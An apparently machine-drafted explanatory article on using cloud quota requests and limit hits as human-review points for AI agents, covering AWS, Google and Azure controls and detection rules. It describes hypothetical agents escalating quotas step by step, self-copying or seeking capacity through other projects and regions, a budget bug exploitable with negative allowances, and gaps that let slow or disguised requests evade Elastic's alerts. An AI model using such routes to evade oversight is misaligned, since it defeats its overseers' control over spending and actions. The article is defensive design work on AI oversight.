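# Quota-increase requests and limit hits as points of human review for AI agents

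## Quotas, limit hits and the case for reviewing them

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and network capacity, and sets a quota, or ceiling, on how much of each a customer may use. Engineers used to be the ones who hit quotas, and they would then ask the provider for more. AI agents now hit quotas too, because some have tools that rent machines. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little supervision.

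An AI agent can rent machines, which engineers call provisioning, without anyone typing a command after the first instruction. Suppose a company asks a research agent to compare twenty versions of a statistical model. The agent writes the code, estimates that one machine would need a week, and requests ten virtual machines through the cloud provider's programming interface. (A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer; its size is usually given in virtual processors.) The provider checks that the agent's credentials permit the request and that the quota has room, then starts the machines and begins charging for them. The agent copies its code across, collects the results and, if all goes well, deletes the machines. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment,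 detects an anomaly and responds by itself, perhaps by renting more resources. In that case, the cost becomes visible only after the budget is gone.

### What a quota restricts

Google Cloud distinguishes three kinds of quota in its documentation:

- An allocation quota restricts how much of a resource a customer holds: with a quota of 100 virtual machines of one type and 99 already running, a request for ten more fails, though a request for one would succeed.
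- A rate quota restricts consumption over a period: a customer with 1,000 requests a day to some service who has used them all waits until midnight Pacific Time.
- A concurrent quota restricts how many operations run at the same moment, usually slow ones, such as commands to create machines, some of which run for as long as an hour.

When a customer exceeds any of these quotas, the system usually blocks access, and the task keeps failing with an error until there is room. Such a failure, or a delay with the same cause, is a limit hit. The customer can delete idle machines to make room, wait for a rate quota to reset, or ask for a higher quota, which is an increase request. Google also has system limits, such as those on file sizes, that nobody can raise.

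Quotas exist to keep one customer from crowding out the others, so most apply to a project, the unit into which Google's customers divide their resources. All the applications in a project, including any agents, share its quotas. If forty agents work in one project and one of them gets a quota error, the other thirty-nine may have used up the quota. A reviewer who looks only at the agent that hit the limit could easily examine the wrong one.

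### Whose limit it is, and what happens there

For that reason, an organisation that runs many agents has reason to set its own limits. A provider quota is the limit a cloud provider sets for a customer's account or project. An internal cap is a lower limit that the organisation sets for a single agent and must enforce with its own software. The difference matters for review because the organisation decides who may raise an internal cap, whereas requests to raise a provider quota go to the provider, whose software usually decides them.

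The running example is a hypothetical company with 500 coding and research agents on one cloud account. Each agent has an internal cap of 64 virtual processors and has to ask for a higher cap if it needs more.

If those agents all ran at their caps, they would use 32,000 virtual processors, and the provider quota on the account may well be lower than that. An agent can therefore fail while it is far below its own cap, because other agents are using most of the quota. It can also reach its cap while the account has plenty of room. Only reaching the cap gives a reviewer much information about the individual agent.

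*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, enforces caps with a preliminary check and a separate reservation. The check rejects an operation that cannot fit under the cap, but it sets nothing aside. With the check alone, two helper programs working for the same agent could each find 32 processors free and each take 32, exceeding the cap. Before an operation starts, the reservation records the maximum it may use, and afterwards the observed figure replaces that maximum. The design also charges each use to the agent that acts and to every agent above it in the delegation chain, so delegating work does not give an agent more room under its cap.

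*Agent libOS* also states explicitly that its budgets limit how much permitted work may run but do not authorise the work. A cap of 64 processors, for example, does not determine whether the agent should be using any of them for its current task.

Limits also differ in what happens when an agent reaches them. Most only block the agent. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, stops a run as soon as any of its budgets for tokens (the units of text in which model use is counted), tool calls or dollars reaches zero. It also has a separate kind of step that the model may request but only an approver can decide, though running out of budget does not by itself bring in the approver. A checkpoint combines a limit with a decision by a person, so the agent gets no more of a resource until that person, the reviewer, has decided on the event.

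Blocking agents at the limit without human review is cheap, needs nobody on duty, and leaves agents no way to argue for an exception. But it treats an agent with a legitimate large job the same as one stuck in a loop, and an organisation whose legitimate jobs keep failing at the cap will eventually raise it for everyone.

### The argument for a checkpoint

Set out in steps, the case for putting a person at this point runs as follows.

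1. People cannot approve every action of a long-running agent, so they must choose which actions to examine.
2. A request for more resources is rarer than an ordinary action.
3. The request comes before the larger use, so a refusal can still prevent it.
4. Software outside the agent logs the request, so the reviewer does not depend on the agent's own account of what happened.
5. Therefore a person who reviews such requests gets useful control over agents at a small cost in attention.

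Each of the four premises is plausible, and each rests on an assumption that an organisation could get wrong.

The safest of these claims is that people cannot approve everything. Foster observes that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a prototype in which a control layer handles the tool calls of small teams of agents. In its three demonstration scenarios, runs averaged between 16.8 and 32.2 tool calls. If each of the company's 500 agents generated one such run, a person approving every call would face between 8,400 and 16,100 decisions. These demonstrations were short; the same paper mentions a coding agent that ran for 25 hours.

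But the premise helps the argument only if people examine the events that remain. The prototype stopped for human review only on selected occasions, yet it still stopped between 1.3 and 9.3 times per run, or 650 to 4,650 times across 500 agents. A script approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended. The experiment therefore shows that software can pause an agent at a chosen point and record a decision, but it doesn't show whether a person would have read the request. A reviewer with too many requests is likely to read them badly.

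Quota-increase requests and limit hits will be rare only if the organisation sets its caps above the level of normal work and counts the events sensibly. With a cap of 64 processors, requests should be uncommon if jobs typically need 40, but if they typically need 80, a typical job would begin with one. Limit hits can mislead even more, because an agent that meets an error often tries again. An agent that has used its daily allowance of 1,000 requests by noon and keeps retrying could produce thousands of limit hits before midnight, all from one ordinary mistake. Software can multiply increase requests as well. Google, for example, offers a tool that files them automatically as a customer's use approaches the quota.

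The company also cannot count on an agent to ask for more quota in time. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can predict how much budget they will need. At each step of a task, agents had to predict a lower and an upper bound on the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four test environments, the correlation between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its budget was only about 0.35. A capable agent may therefore hit the cap without having requested an increase. That is a reason for a checkpoint to cover limit hits as well as requests, despite the noise that limit hits bring.

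The third premise, about timing, makes the checkpoint more attractive than the alternatives. Lin and colleagues note that organisations mostly measure the cost of agents after the work is done, when it is too late to refuse the spending. A reviewer can still refuse a request for 512 processors, because the agent has only 64 when it asks. *Agent libOS* illustrates why the order matters. If its accounting fails after an action has affected something outside the system, the accounting cannot undo that effect.

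This premise rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent has no other way to get the resource. Google's quotas mostly apply to a single project, so an agent with credentials for three projects may have three provider quotas to draw on. Bugs can also let an agent get around a limit. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts when an agent split its budget with a helper, so an agent could increase its own remaining budget by giving the helper a negative allowance. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. Such a bug matters even if the agent is not scheming, because an agent that tries things until something works may stumble into it.

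The other assumption is that the harm comes from using more resources. This is true by definition for a runaway bill and plausible for an agent that copies itself onto new machines or starts a large computation nobody ordered. It is false for an agent that deletes a production database, which takes very little computing power, and the checkpoint does not prevent harms that stay under the cap.

The log's value depends on every route to the resource passing through the point that keeps the log, and on the agent being unable to alter the record. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, calls the first condition complete mediation and builds a security design around it for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, so it places some rules in the server that receives every command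 to the cluster. Those rules still hold if the agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway. Luo and Leon-Garcia likewise have the control layer, rather than the agent, produce the audit record.

Even a perfect log can verify only part of what a reviewer reads. It can establish which agent asked, when, and for how many processors. But the agent writes the explanation of why it needs them, and a log kept outside the agent will record that explanation even if it is false.

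### Who recommends review at such points

Singapore organised an international exchange on AI safety in May 2026. Its results, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight. This principle starts from the first premise above, that people can no longer approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It therefore calls for people to make structured decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's own governance framework for AI names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. The framework does not list quota requests, but its triggers can be applied to them.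 An internal cap fits reasonably well as a user-defined boundary, and a sudden demand for eight times the usual number of machines fits as outlier behaviour.

Several technical papers from 2026 address limits on agents more directly. In *Agent-Native Applications*, the software coordinating a group of agents calls for human review when a pattern such as unusual behaviour or accumulating cost warrants it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, treats a budget as both a way to save money and a mechanical point at which the agent must stop, escalate or roll back. Foster wants explicit escalation policies that weigh the burden of interrupting people against the risk of letting the agent proceed, and would put a budget governor in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent. Podala Narasimha lists fan-out that exhausts quotas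 or budgets among ten classes of threat, and proposes countering it with capped budgets, limits on the rate of actions, and circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs).

This is agreement among designers and should be weighed as such. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works, and Luo and Leon-Garcia say that their counts are not an evaluation of security. Their prototype does include a similar checkpoint, though. In a sample specification, a research agent must give a reason and wait for a person's approval before it gets a new tool for fetching web pages. The same specification limits a run to one dollar and three minutes, but the printed excerpt has no corresponding procedure for an agent that wants to spend more.

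## Finding out who decides on a request, and putting a person in the path

By default, an agent with the right credentials can send a quota-increase request straight to the cloud provider, so nobody at the company with 500 agents decides whether the request succeeds. Before adding a checkpoint, the company needs to know what currently happens to these requests.

### The path through AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a person request a quota increase on a web page and software request one with a single command. The command includes a code for the service, a code for the quota and the desired value. The syntax in AWS's *RequestServiceQuotaIncrease* (2019) has only two other fields, one to identify a particular resource and one to allow a support case, so it has no field for explaining why the increase is needed.

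According to *Requesting a quota increase*, AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically, while larger ones go to AWS Support. A request starts as "Pending". Once its status changes to "Quota requested", the customer can see a case number and follow the case. Support staff can approve, deny or partially approve the request. AWS warns that an increase might take a couple of days to take effect.

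The guide gives no figure for what counts as "smaller." If the company's account has a quota of 10,000 virtual processors and an agent asks for 11,000, AWS may well approve the request automatically, and the company would find out only by checking.

### The paths through Google Cloud and Azure

To request a quota change on Google Cloud, a person selects the quota on a web page and types the new value, sometimes with a short description. If the request requires review, Google Cloud emails an acknowledgment and later the decision. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* describes how software can instead set a "preferred value" through a programming interface. The software then reads back a "granted value", which is lower than the preferred one if Google approved only part of the request.

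Google Cloud says automated systems evaluate most quota-increase requests, using criteria that include whether the resource is available and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. It withholds the full criteria, partly to be fair to all customers and partly to prevent manipulation. Some requests are escalated to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider a customer's particular circumstances. Because the full criteria are withheld, a customer can't predict which of its agents' requests a person will see. Withholding them also doesn't stop software from requesting smaller and smaller amounts until one is approved.

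Azure, Microsoft's cloud, works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the customer enters a number, submits it, and usually hears within a few minutes whether Azure can fulfil the request. If it can't, the customer can open a support request, which a support engineer handles.

### What the provider is judging

A provider mainly considers whether it has the capacity and whether the account qualifies for more. New or little-used AWS accounts may have quotas below the default, and Google may ask for payment in advance. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* says that quotas are meant to keep resources available and prevent customers from accidentally provisioning more than they need. The second purpose is close to the company's own concern, but AWS does not know what the company told the agent to do, so it can't tell whether the agent needs the machines.

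Some requests do involve a purpose. *Best Practices for Requesting Quota Increase for Azure OpenAI Models* (ellienosrat, 2025) advises customers of Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, to work out their use case and expected usage before they apply. But a support engineer has only the customer's account of the use case and can't compare it with the agent's instructions. Someone at the customer's company can, which is the main reason for the company to have its own reviewer even when the provider has one.

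### Tools that file requests unprompted

AWS, like Google, has a tool that can file increase requests by itself, called Automatic Management. The version that AWS (2025) released on 7 October only monitored quotas and sent notifications. On 25 November, AWS (2025) announced that the tool could also raise quotas. It has two modes, which AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* sets out:

- In Notify Only mode, the tool sends a message when use reaches 80% of a quota and another at 95%. It files nothing.
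- In Notify and Auto-Adjust mode, it files an increase request when use passes 80%, and again when use passes 95%. It sends no usage warning at 80%.

In the second mode, the tool can file a request before anyone gets a warning about usage. AWS tells the customer the outcome, according to its *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*. These requests never become support cases, so AWS's support staff don't see them. If the software refuses one, the customer gets the result "NOT_APPROVED" without a reason, and AWS advises filing a manual request, which may still succeed. An agent with permission to file requests could do this by itself.

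It is unclear how well the automatic mode works. AWS's *UpdateAutoManagement* (2019, the date of the interface version), the reference entry for changing modes, lists both modes but describes only Notify Only as available. Wittig (2026), in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?*, tested the automatic mode by creating 50 interfaces of one type to reach their quota, and no increase came. This was one person's test of one quota, and AWS may have fixed the fault since. A company should check the mode and request history in its own account.

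Google's quota adjuster tries to raise a quota, typically by 10 to 20%, when peak use approaches it. It never tries to lower one. Google Cloud's list of covered quotas includes several that matter for agents: those on processors and virtual machines, and some of those on GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on. The list also includes the number of requests per minute that a project may send to Google's generative models, so an agent could get more model calls as well as more machines.

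When a company turns on the adjuster for a project, it applies to every supported quota there. When Google adds support for another quota, the adjuster starts raising that one too. Someone who found nothing worrying in the list of supported quotas a year ago would therefore have to check it again.

Customers can also build such tools themselves. A sample rule for Cloud Custodian, an open-source program for managing cloud accounts, requests 1.2 times the existing quota. Microsoft advises Azure customers to ask for 10 to 20% more when use exceeds their target, partly because this improves the chance of approval.

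An AI agent can also file the requests. *AWS Service Quota Agent* (Jamison, 2026), a prompt in AWS's library for startups, has an agent scan more than ten services, flag quotas that are close to running out, and project which ones will fail at a given scale. The agent then files increase requests, but only after the user explicitly confirms each one. This confirmation is a checkpoint of a sort, but the agent needs credentials with write access to file requests, so if the confirmation exists only in the prompt, nothing outside the agent enforces it.

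### How small steps add up

An increase of 10 or 20% looks harmless, and a reviewer who saw one might approve it without much thought. But each step starts from the result of the last. If a quota begins at Q and grows by a fraction r at each step, then after n steps it is

Q × (1 + r)ⁿ.

A quota of 100 units therefore grows to about 259 after ten increases of 10%, and to about 619 after ten increases of 20%. It passes eight times its original value after twenty-two increases of 10%, or twelve of 20%. A company that would certainly question a request for eight times as many machines could reach that level without ever seeing an unusual request.

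The adjuster raises the quota again only when use approaches the new value. In an ordinary business this limits growth, because customers don't arrive just because there is room for them. It may not limit an agent that splits its work across as many machines as it can get. Such an agent could fill a quota of 100, fill it again after the adjuster raises it to 120, and continue at 144, with each increase allowing the growth that triggers the next.

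In *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, a page of design advice, AWS says customers may automate increase requests for critical workloads but warns them to test the automation carefully to avoid "runaway action such as a growth feedback loop". The page reports no case of this happening. The loop would also end when the provider refused an increase, as Google sometimes does when it can't raise a quota beyond a certain value. Google's description of the adjuster gives no minimum time between steps, so it is hard to say how long ten steps would take.

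The quota also stays at 619 after the agent stops and someone deletes its machines, because the adjuster does not lower quotas. AWS, for example, charges for the resources a customer uses and not for a higher quota, so the bill would not show the change. The next agent that goes wrong would have a limit six times as high.

### When automatic increases are worth having

The case for automatic increases is that they prevent outages. If an online shop's traffic doubles at three in the morning and the shop reaches its quota on requests to a storage service, customers see errors until someone raises the quota. A reviewer would approve this increase at once, so waiting for one to wake up would only prolong the outage.

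That argument is the stronger one for quotas where demand comes from the company's customers and a higher limit gives an agent little it could misuse. Waiting for a person to approve these requests delays the increase and protects very little. Google's list has many such quotas, including the volume of log entries a project may write per minute, the rate at which it may send monitoring data, and the number of backups in a region.

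In projects where agents work, human review is better than automatic approval for requests for more processors, GPUs, virtual machines or model calls. If an agent that compares statistical models has to wait until morning for more machines, the comparison is finished a day later. If software approves the increase while the agent is stuck in a loop, the company pays for the extra machines the loop uses.

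A customer-facing service that runs on virtual machines is harder to handle, because it needs the same quotas that the company least wants agents to raise. The simplest answer is to put the service and the agents in separate projects and allow automatic increases only in the first. The company could also write its own software that requests increases up to a ceiling. Google's interface lets a customer's program file a request when use reaches, say, 80% of a quota. With a starting quota of 100, steps of 20% and a ceiling of 150, the program could file for 120 and then 144 without review. The next step, to about 173, would exceed the ceiling and go to a person.

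The outage argument also depends on how quickly the software reacts. Wittig found that Automatic Management took between one and three hours to detect that use had reached a quota. A sudden rush of customers could be over by then. Automation adds little for a product launch or another event with a known date, because a person can raise the quota the week before.

### Restoring the human decision

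For quotas that do need human review, the company has to change the process so that the agent asks the company first and a reviewer decides before anyone raises the agent's cap or files a request with the provider.

The first step is to list everything that can raise a quota, since there is usually more than the obvious command. AWS's (2019) operations for its quota service include creating a support case, putting a request into a template, and starting or changing Automatic Management. Google has separate permissions for the web page and the newer API, so removing one may leave the other in place.

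| Provider | What allows an agent to file | Other routes to check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The permission `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` | Support cases, templates for new accounts, Automatic Management |
| Google Cloud | The permissions `serviceusage.quotas.update` and `cloudquotas.quotas.update` | The quota adjuster, which a folder or the whole organisation may have switched on; creation of new projects, which have quotas of their own |
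| Azure | The Quota Request Operator role or the Contributor role | Support tickets, requests for a group of subscriptions |

An agent may well have Azure's broad Contributor role so that it can create machines, and the role also lets it request a higher quota.

Past requests can reveal routes that the inventory missed. AWS keeps increase requests for 90 days, with the caller's identity, according to its *How can I request, view, and manage service quota increase requests*. Google's list of increase requests can cover every project in an organisation and can be filtered for those from the quota adjuster. Microsoft's interface returns a year of requests. It is harder to tell whether a person decided a request. Control Plane, a smaller provider, makes this clear with a response field that marks automatic approvals.

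The company should then reserve the permission to file for a few named roles and remove it from the agents. Telling an agent not to file is not enough. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever they intended. On AWS, a company can cap what a role can do with a permission boundary, and can set a policy that denies the action across all its accounts. An agent built on Jamison's prompt should therefore have only read access. It could still scan quotas and draft requests, which a person in one of the named roles would file.

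Many agents reach AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. AWS marks requests that come through the MCP servers it runs, so a company can write a rule that denies marked requests without affecting human users of the same role. The rule is useful as an extra layer, but the agent's role still has to lack the permission, because an agent that can run shell commands can call AWS directly, and AWS doesn't mark those requests.

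The company should next set internal caps below the provider quota, with some room to spare. Suppose the provider quota is 10,000 virtual processors and the company holds its agents' combined use to 6,000. If a reviewer approves an increase for one agent from 64 to 512, the company can apply it immediately. If the agents were already using the whole provider quota, the company would also have to wait for the provider after the reviewer approved the increase.

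Google customers can set such a limit on a whole project by changing the quota to less than its default value. Google calls this a quota override, or capping usage. The quota adjuster files no requests for a quota with a manual cap, so capping the processor and GPU quotas keeps them out of its reach while it goes on raising the others. A manual cap has limits of its own, though:

- Not every service supports one.
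- It covers the project as a whole, not a single agent.
- Anyone with permission to change the quota can remove it by ticking a box and entering a value at or above the default.

The last of these means that the cap protects the company only if the agents have already lost that permission.

AWS and Azure give less help here because neither accepts requests to lower a quota, so the company has to enforce its caps with its own software. On AWS, it should also set Automatic Management to Notify Only or exclude the quotas it wants a person to decide. Azure does have quota groups, which Microsoft describes as a way to request one pool of processors and distribute it among subscriptions (the units into which customers divide their accounts). A company could leave part of the pool undistributed and let a reviewer hand it out.

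Each agent also needs its own identity. If forty agents share a role, the caller's identity in the AWS history doesn't show which of them made the request. Coding assistants on a developer's machine often use the developer's credentials, so the log shows a request from the developer. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, each with a tag such as "Usage: Agent", so that the company can find them all. When the quota adjuster files a request, the company has to identify the agent responsible from its own usage records.

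Finally, the company should test that a request stops where it should. AWS recommends testing quota automation outside production accounts, with lower thresholds. The tester takes an agent's credentials and tries every route in the table, through both MCP and a shell, and each attempt should fail for lack of permission. Then a test agent uses a resource until it passes 80% and then 95% of the quota. The quota should stay the same, and the event should reach the reviewer. The tester should also approve one request to make sure an approved agent gets its machines.

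Tests of this kind can pass for the wrong reason. Automatic Management can take up to 24 hours to begin monitoring after someone switches it on, so a ten-minute test would show no automatic increase even if one was coming. Google offers the quota adjuster only to projects with enough usage history, which a new test project may not have, so the company has to check the production project's own settings and past requests.

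The tests need repeating because providers change how their controls work. Customers could once block agents from using the AWS MCP Server with rules that named the server's own actions. AWS now says that those rules no longer work and that customers must rewrite them. If a company relied on such a rule to stop quota requests and tested it only once, before the change, its records would show a successful test even though the rule no longer blocks anything.

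## Choosing which events to send for review

Because the agents can no longer ask the provider for more capacity directly, their requests go to the company, which has to choose which events a person should review. The candidates are increase requests, repeated limit hits, and unusual provisioning, which means renting resources, or preparing to, in a way that differs from the agent's normal work.

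Most published rules for spotting such events come from cloud security. They are mainly meant to catch intruders who steal a customer's credentials and rent machines at the customer's expense, often to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that goes wrong uses its own credentials from its usual machine, so rules based on unfamiliar identities or network addresses will tend to miss it. Rules based on the account's activity may still work.

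### Increase requests

An agent that asks for more than its 64 virtual processors may have a larger job than whoever set the cap expected. It may also have taken on work that nobody gave it, or failed to delete the machines from its last job. Or an intruder, not the agent, may have made the request. CraftedSignal's *Detection of Anomalous AWS Service Quota Increases* (2026), an advisory for security teams, warns that intruders request increases to mine cryptocurrency, flood websites with traffic, send phishing emails in bulk or test stolen passwords on a large scale.

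The most common innocent cause is probably a badly set cap, which the company can usually identify from its own records. If thirty of the forty agents that test statistical models ask to go from 64 processors to 96 in the same week, the cap is too low for that kind of job, and someone should raise it once instead of approving thirty requests. If only one of the forty asks, and the usage records show that most of its 64 processors are idle, a badly set cap doesn't explain the request. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent's assigned task has changed and which of its machines still belong to a running job.

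Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs, created a rule for increase requests on 24 August 2026. Elastic's *AWS Service Quota Increase Requested by Rare Identity* (2026) works as follows:

1. The rule searches CloudTrail, the log in which AWS records customers' commands, for `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`, and keeps only the commands that succeeded. (A command succeeds when AWS accepts it for processing, whatever AWS later decides about the increase.)
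2. It discards commands that came through Terraform, Pulumi, Ansible or CloudFormation, which are tools that create cloud resources from a written configuration. It recognises them by the user agent, a line of text with which a program identifies itself.
3. It checks whether the same identity has made such a request in the past seven days.
4. If there was none, it raises an alert with the identity, the service, the quota and the requested value.

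Reviewing the first quota-increase request from each set of credentials can help catch stolen ones. A cloud operations team often requests increases, but a web server has no reason to, so a first request from the web server's credentials is worth reviewing.

This rule works poorly for a persistent agent. Suppose an agent could file its own requests, and each day it requested and received 20% more processors. The rule would flag the first request, for 77 processors. On every later day, the seven-day history would already contain a request, so there would be no alert. After twelve days the agent would have about 571 processors, and the company would have received one alert, about an increase of 13. If the agent had instead made a request every eight days, each one would have raised an alert. The problem is worse when agents share an identity, because one agent's request then prevents alerts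 about all the others' requests for a week.

CraftedSignal recommends excluding the infrastructure tools to reduce false alarms, which makes sense where engineers use them for routine changes. But a coding agent may well work through Terraform, and the rule then ignores its requests. The caller also supplies the user-agent string, so any program can identify itself as Terraform.

Reporting only successful commands matters most for a company that has already removed its agents' permission to file quota-increase requests. Every attempt by an agent then fails, so the rule would report none of them. By contrast, Elastic's *Update v8.19.28*, a list of new detection rules, includes one for AWS accounts that try to leave their organisation's control, and that rule also counts denied attempts, on the grounds that a blocked call is just as strong a signal of intent as a successful one.

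Requests can also go through support cases, which Elastic's rule does not search. A rule from the monitoring software company Datadog, *Unusual AWS identity requesting limit increase*, looks for `CreateCase` commands that ask for a higher limit. Datadog advises the analyst to check whether this user should have made the request from that network address and, if not, to contact the user. If an agent made the request, the person to contact is whoever gave it the task.

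The company therefore needs its own rule for agents. The rule should match any attempt by an agent's role to request a quota increase from AWS, through any tool or route, whether or not AWS accepts the request. It doesn't need a seven-day history, because agents should never make these requests. The most likely innocent explanation is an old script or prompt that still contains the command, and the agent's command log should show whether the attempt came from one.

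Agents send requests to the company's own queue as part of their normal work, and all of these requests can go to the reviewer as long as the caps are sensible. The software should compare each request with both the current cap and the original cap of 64. The reviewer can then see that the twelfth request for another 20% would bring the cap to nearly nine times the starting amount.

### Repeated limit hits

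A single limit hit is weak evidence of anything. A long run of them can come from a program stuck in a loop, a job that needs more than the cap allows, or an agent repeatedly trying different ways to get around the limit. The most common innocent cause is a retry loop, and client software may add automatic retries to those the agent makes.

The logged details of each attempt help to tell these apart. A retry loop repeats the same command at regular or steadily lengthening intervals. An agent looking for another way to get computing capacity changes something each time. It might ask for 128 processors, then 64 in another region (a separate location with its own data centres), then a different type of machine, then the same machines in another project. An engineer might do the same when one type of machine is sold out, so the pattern doesn't prove misuse. But a person should look at it before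 the agent finds a route that works.

The software has to merge repeated events (deduplication) before counting anything, because the reviewer needs only one event however often an agent retries. AWS's own notices cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Wittig found that AWS repeats its notice about a nearly full quota every 24 hours. The notices also lack the codes for the service and the quota, so software that merges them has to use a text description.

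The software recognises a repeat by comparing a few fields, which for an internal cap could be the agent, the task, the resource and the amount requested. If all four match an event that is still open, the software adds one to that event's count and records the time; otherwise it opens a new event. For a provider quota, it should leave the agent out of the comparison, because forty agents in a project that has run out of machines all have the same problem. An event should close when the agent gets its capacity or gives up, or when a reviewer decides. If events never closed, a new problem next month would be counted as a repeat of an old one.

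A counting rule can then decide when a person should review the merged events. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule that an organisation could adapt. In its "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in total, and the user then has to approve actions by hand. Approving the action in question restarts auto mode. Users can't change either limit. The total keeps running through the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

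The two counts catch different agents. Suppose the classifier blocks each action with the same probability p, independently of the others. On average, three blocks in a row then take

(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) actions,

and 20 blocks in total take 20/p. If p is 50%, the streak takes 14 actions and the total takes 40, so the streak usually comes first. If p is 5%, the total takes 400 actions and the streak about 8,400. Real blocks are not independent, since one mistake tends to cause several, but the example explains why the rule has both counts. An agent that makes two blocked attempts and then one permitted action, over and over, never reaches three in a row. It reaches 20 in total on its 29th action.

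Counting blocks before calling a person also spares people many interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block. A rule that called a person at the first block would have interrupted all of those sessions, probably unnecessarily in most cases. Anthropic notes that even repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. A cap can also be wrong because it was set without enough context about the user's work.

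Some of this does not carry over to limit hits. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as risky, whereas a quota error only means that the request would exceed the limit, and the numbers 3 and 20 have no basis in how cloud quotas work. A retry loop would reach three errors in a row within seconds, so the company should count distinct attempts rather than retries. A loop would then count as one attempt however long it ran, so it needs a separate response. For example, if the same attempt keeps failing for an hour, software can pause the job and notify the responsible engineer without involving a reviewer.

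A running total for the whole session also penalises agents for working a long time. An agent that hits one ordinary limit every two hours would reach 20 after 40 hours, however well its work was going. A count over the past 24 hours would stay at 12.

Unattended agents are harder to handle. When Claude Code runs with no user present and no tool to answer its permission prompts, reaching a threshold doesn't alert anyone. The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. If the company's 500 agents run this way, its counting rule has to automatically refuse the agent more machines and put the event in a reviewer's queue. The rule helps only if the reviewer reads the event, and Anthropic's study of human approvers gives reason to doubt that people always do.

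### Unusual provisioning

An agent can also misuse resources without requesting more or hitting a limit, by renting machines within its cap that its task does not need. Some of this shows up in the log as machines in a region where the company has never worked, a type of machine the agent has not used before, or a sudden burst of new machines. These can mean that someone has stolen the credentials, that the agent is copying itself, or that it has started a computation nobody asked for.

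A product launch in Japan can look much the same, with many machines appearing in a new region within an hour. But people plan launches, so an approved change request, a ticket or at least a calendar entry should predate the first machine. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Provisioned Model Throughput Tampering* (2026) raises an alert when anyone creates, changes or deletes reserved capacity on Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS rents out AI models. Elastic advises checking that a matching change request exists and that the identity, program and network address belong to known administrators or automation. An agent that reserves this capacity commits the company to paying for it, so the alert is useful for agents as well as intruders.

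Another approach compares an agent with its own past. Elastic's rule for AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, raises an alert when an agent's role calls an AWS service it has not called before. These agents normally need only models, logs and monitoring, so Elastic treats a sudden call to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, as a strong sign that someone has stolen the role's credentials and is using them elsewhere. The log would contain the same call if the agent itself had started renting machines, so a reviewer should consider both explanations. The rule would be of little use for monitoring the company's research agents, which rent machines as part of their work, because EC2 is no longer new after the first call.

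Reading quotas can be preparation for unusual provisioning, since anyone who plans to rent as many machines as possible will want to know how many the account allows. Elastic's rule *AWS Service Quotas Multi-Region GetServiceQuota Requests* (2024, updated September 2026) looks for this. It covers only `GetServiceQuota` requests for one quota, the number of virtual processors a customer may use in ordinary EC2 machines. It divides time into 30-second slots and counts the regions in which each identity read the quota during each slot. Elastic's description puts the threshold at more than ten regions, but the query raises an alert at ten.

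Elastic rates the alert's severity as low and tags the rule as noisy. A capacity-planning team or a quota-monitoring program may read the same quota across regions. An agent built on Jamison's prompt, which scans for quotas that will run out, could set off the alert on every run if it covered ten regions quickly enough. To tell legitimate uses from an intruder, Elastic suggests checking whether the company uses those regions, which program and network the commands came from, and whether the same identity later started machines. The last check is the most useful for agents, because an agent's program and network will look normal even when it behaves abnormally.

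The rule has several gaps:

- It misses slow readers. An agent that waits five seconds between regions reads about six in each slot and never reaches ten.
- The slots are fixed, so a fast reader can escape by luck. If an agent reads the quota in 16 regions within 20 seconds and a slot ends halfway through, the rule counts eight and eight.
- It ignores every other quota, including those for GPU machines, which an AI agent may want more.
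- It ignores anyone who reads the quota in one region and uses only that region.

A company could fix the second of these with a time window that moves with each command, and the third by adding more quota codes. Agents that read quotas slowly are harder to catch without also flagging every capacity planner. It seems better to record quota reads without sending them to a person, and to raise an event only if the same agent then attempts a launch or requests an increase.

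### The cryptomining campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign against AWS customers that began on 2 November 2025. The intruders had stolen credentials with nearly full administrative rights, and they used scripts throughout. They first read the EC2 quotas to learn how many machines they could start. Then they sent launch commands in a test mode, which checks permissions without starting anything.

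After that they created dozens of clusters to run a mining program, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. They also created 14 groups of machines that grow automatically, with settings that started a group at 20 machines and let it grow to 999. If all 14 had those settings, they would have started with 280 machines in total and been allowed to grow to 13,986. Once the groups had used up their quotas, the intruders launched more machines directly to take whatever remained. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

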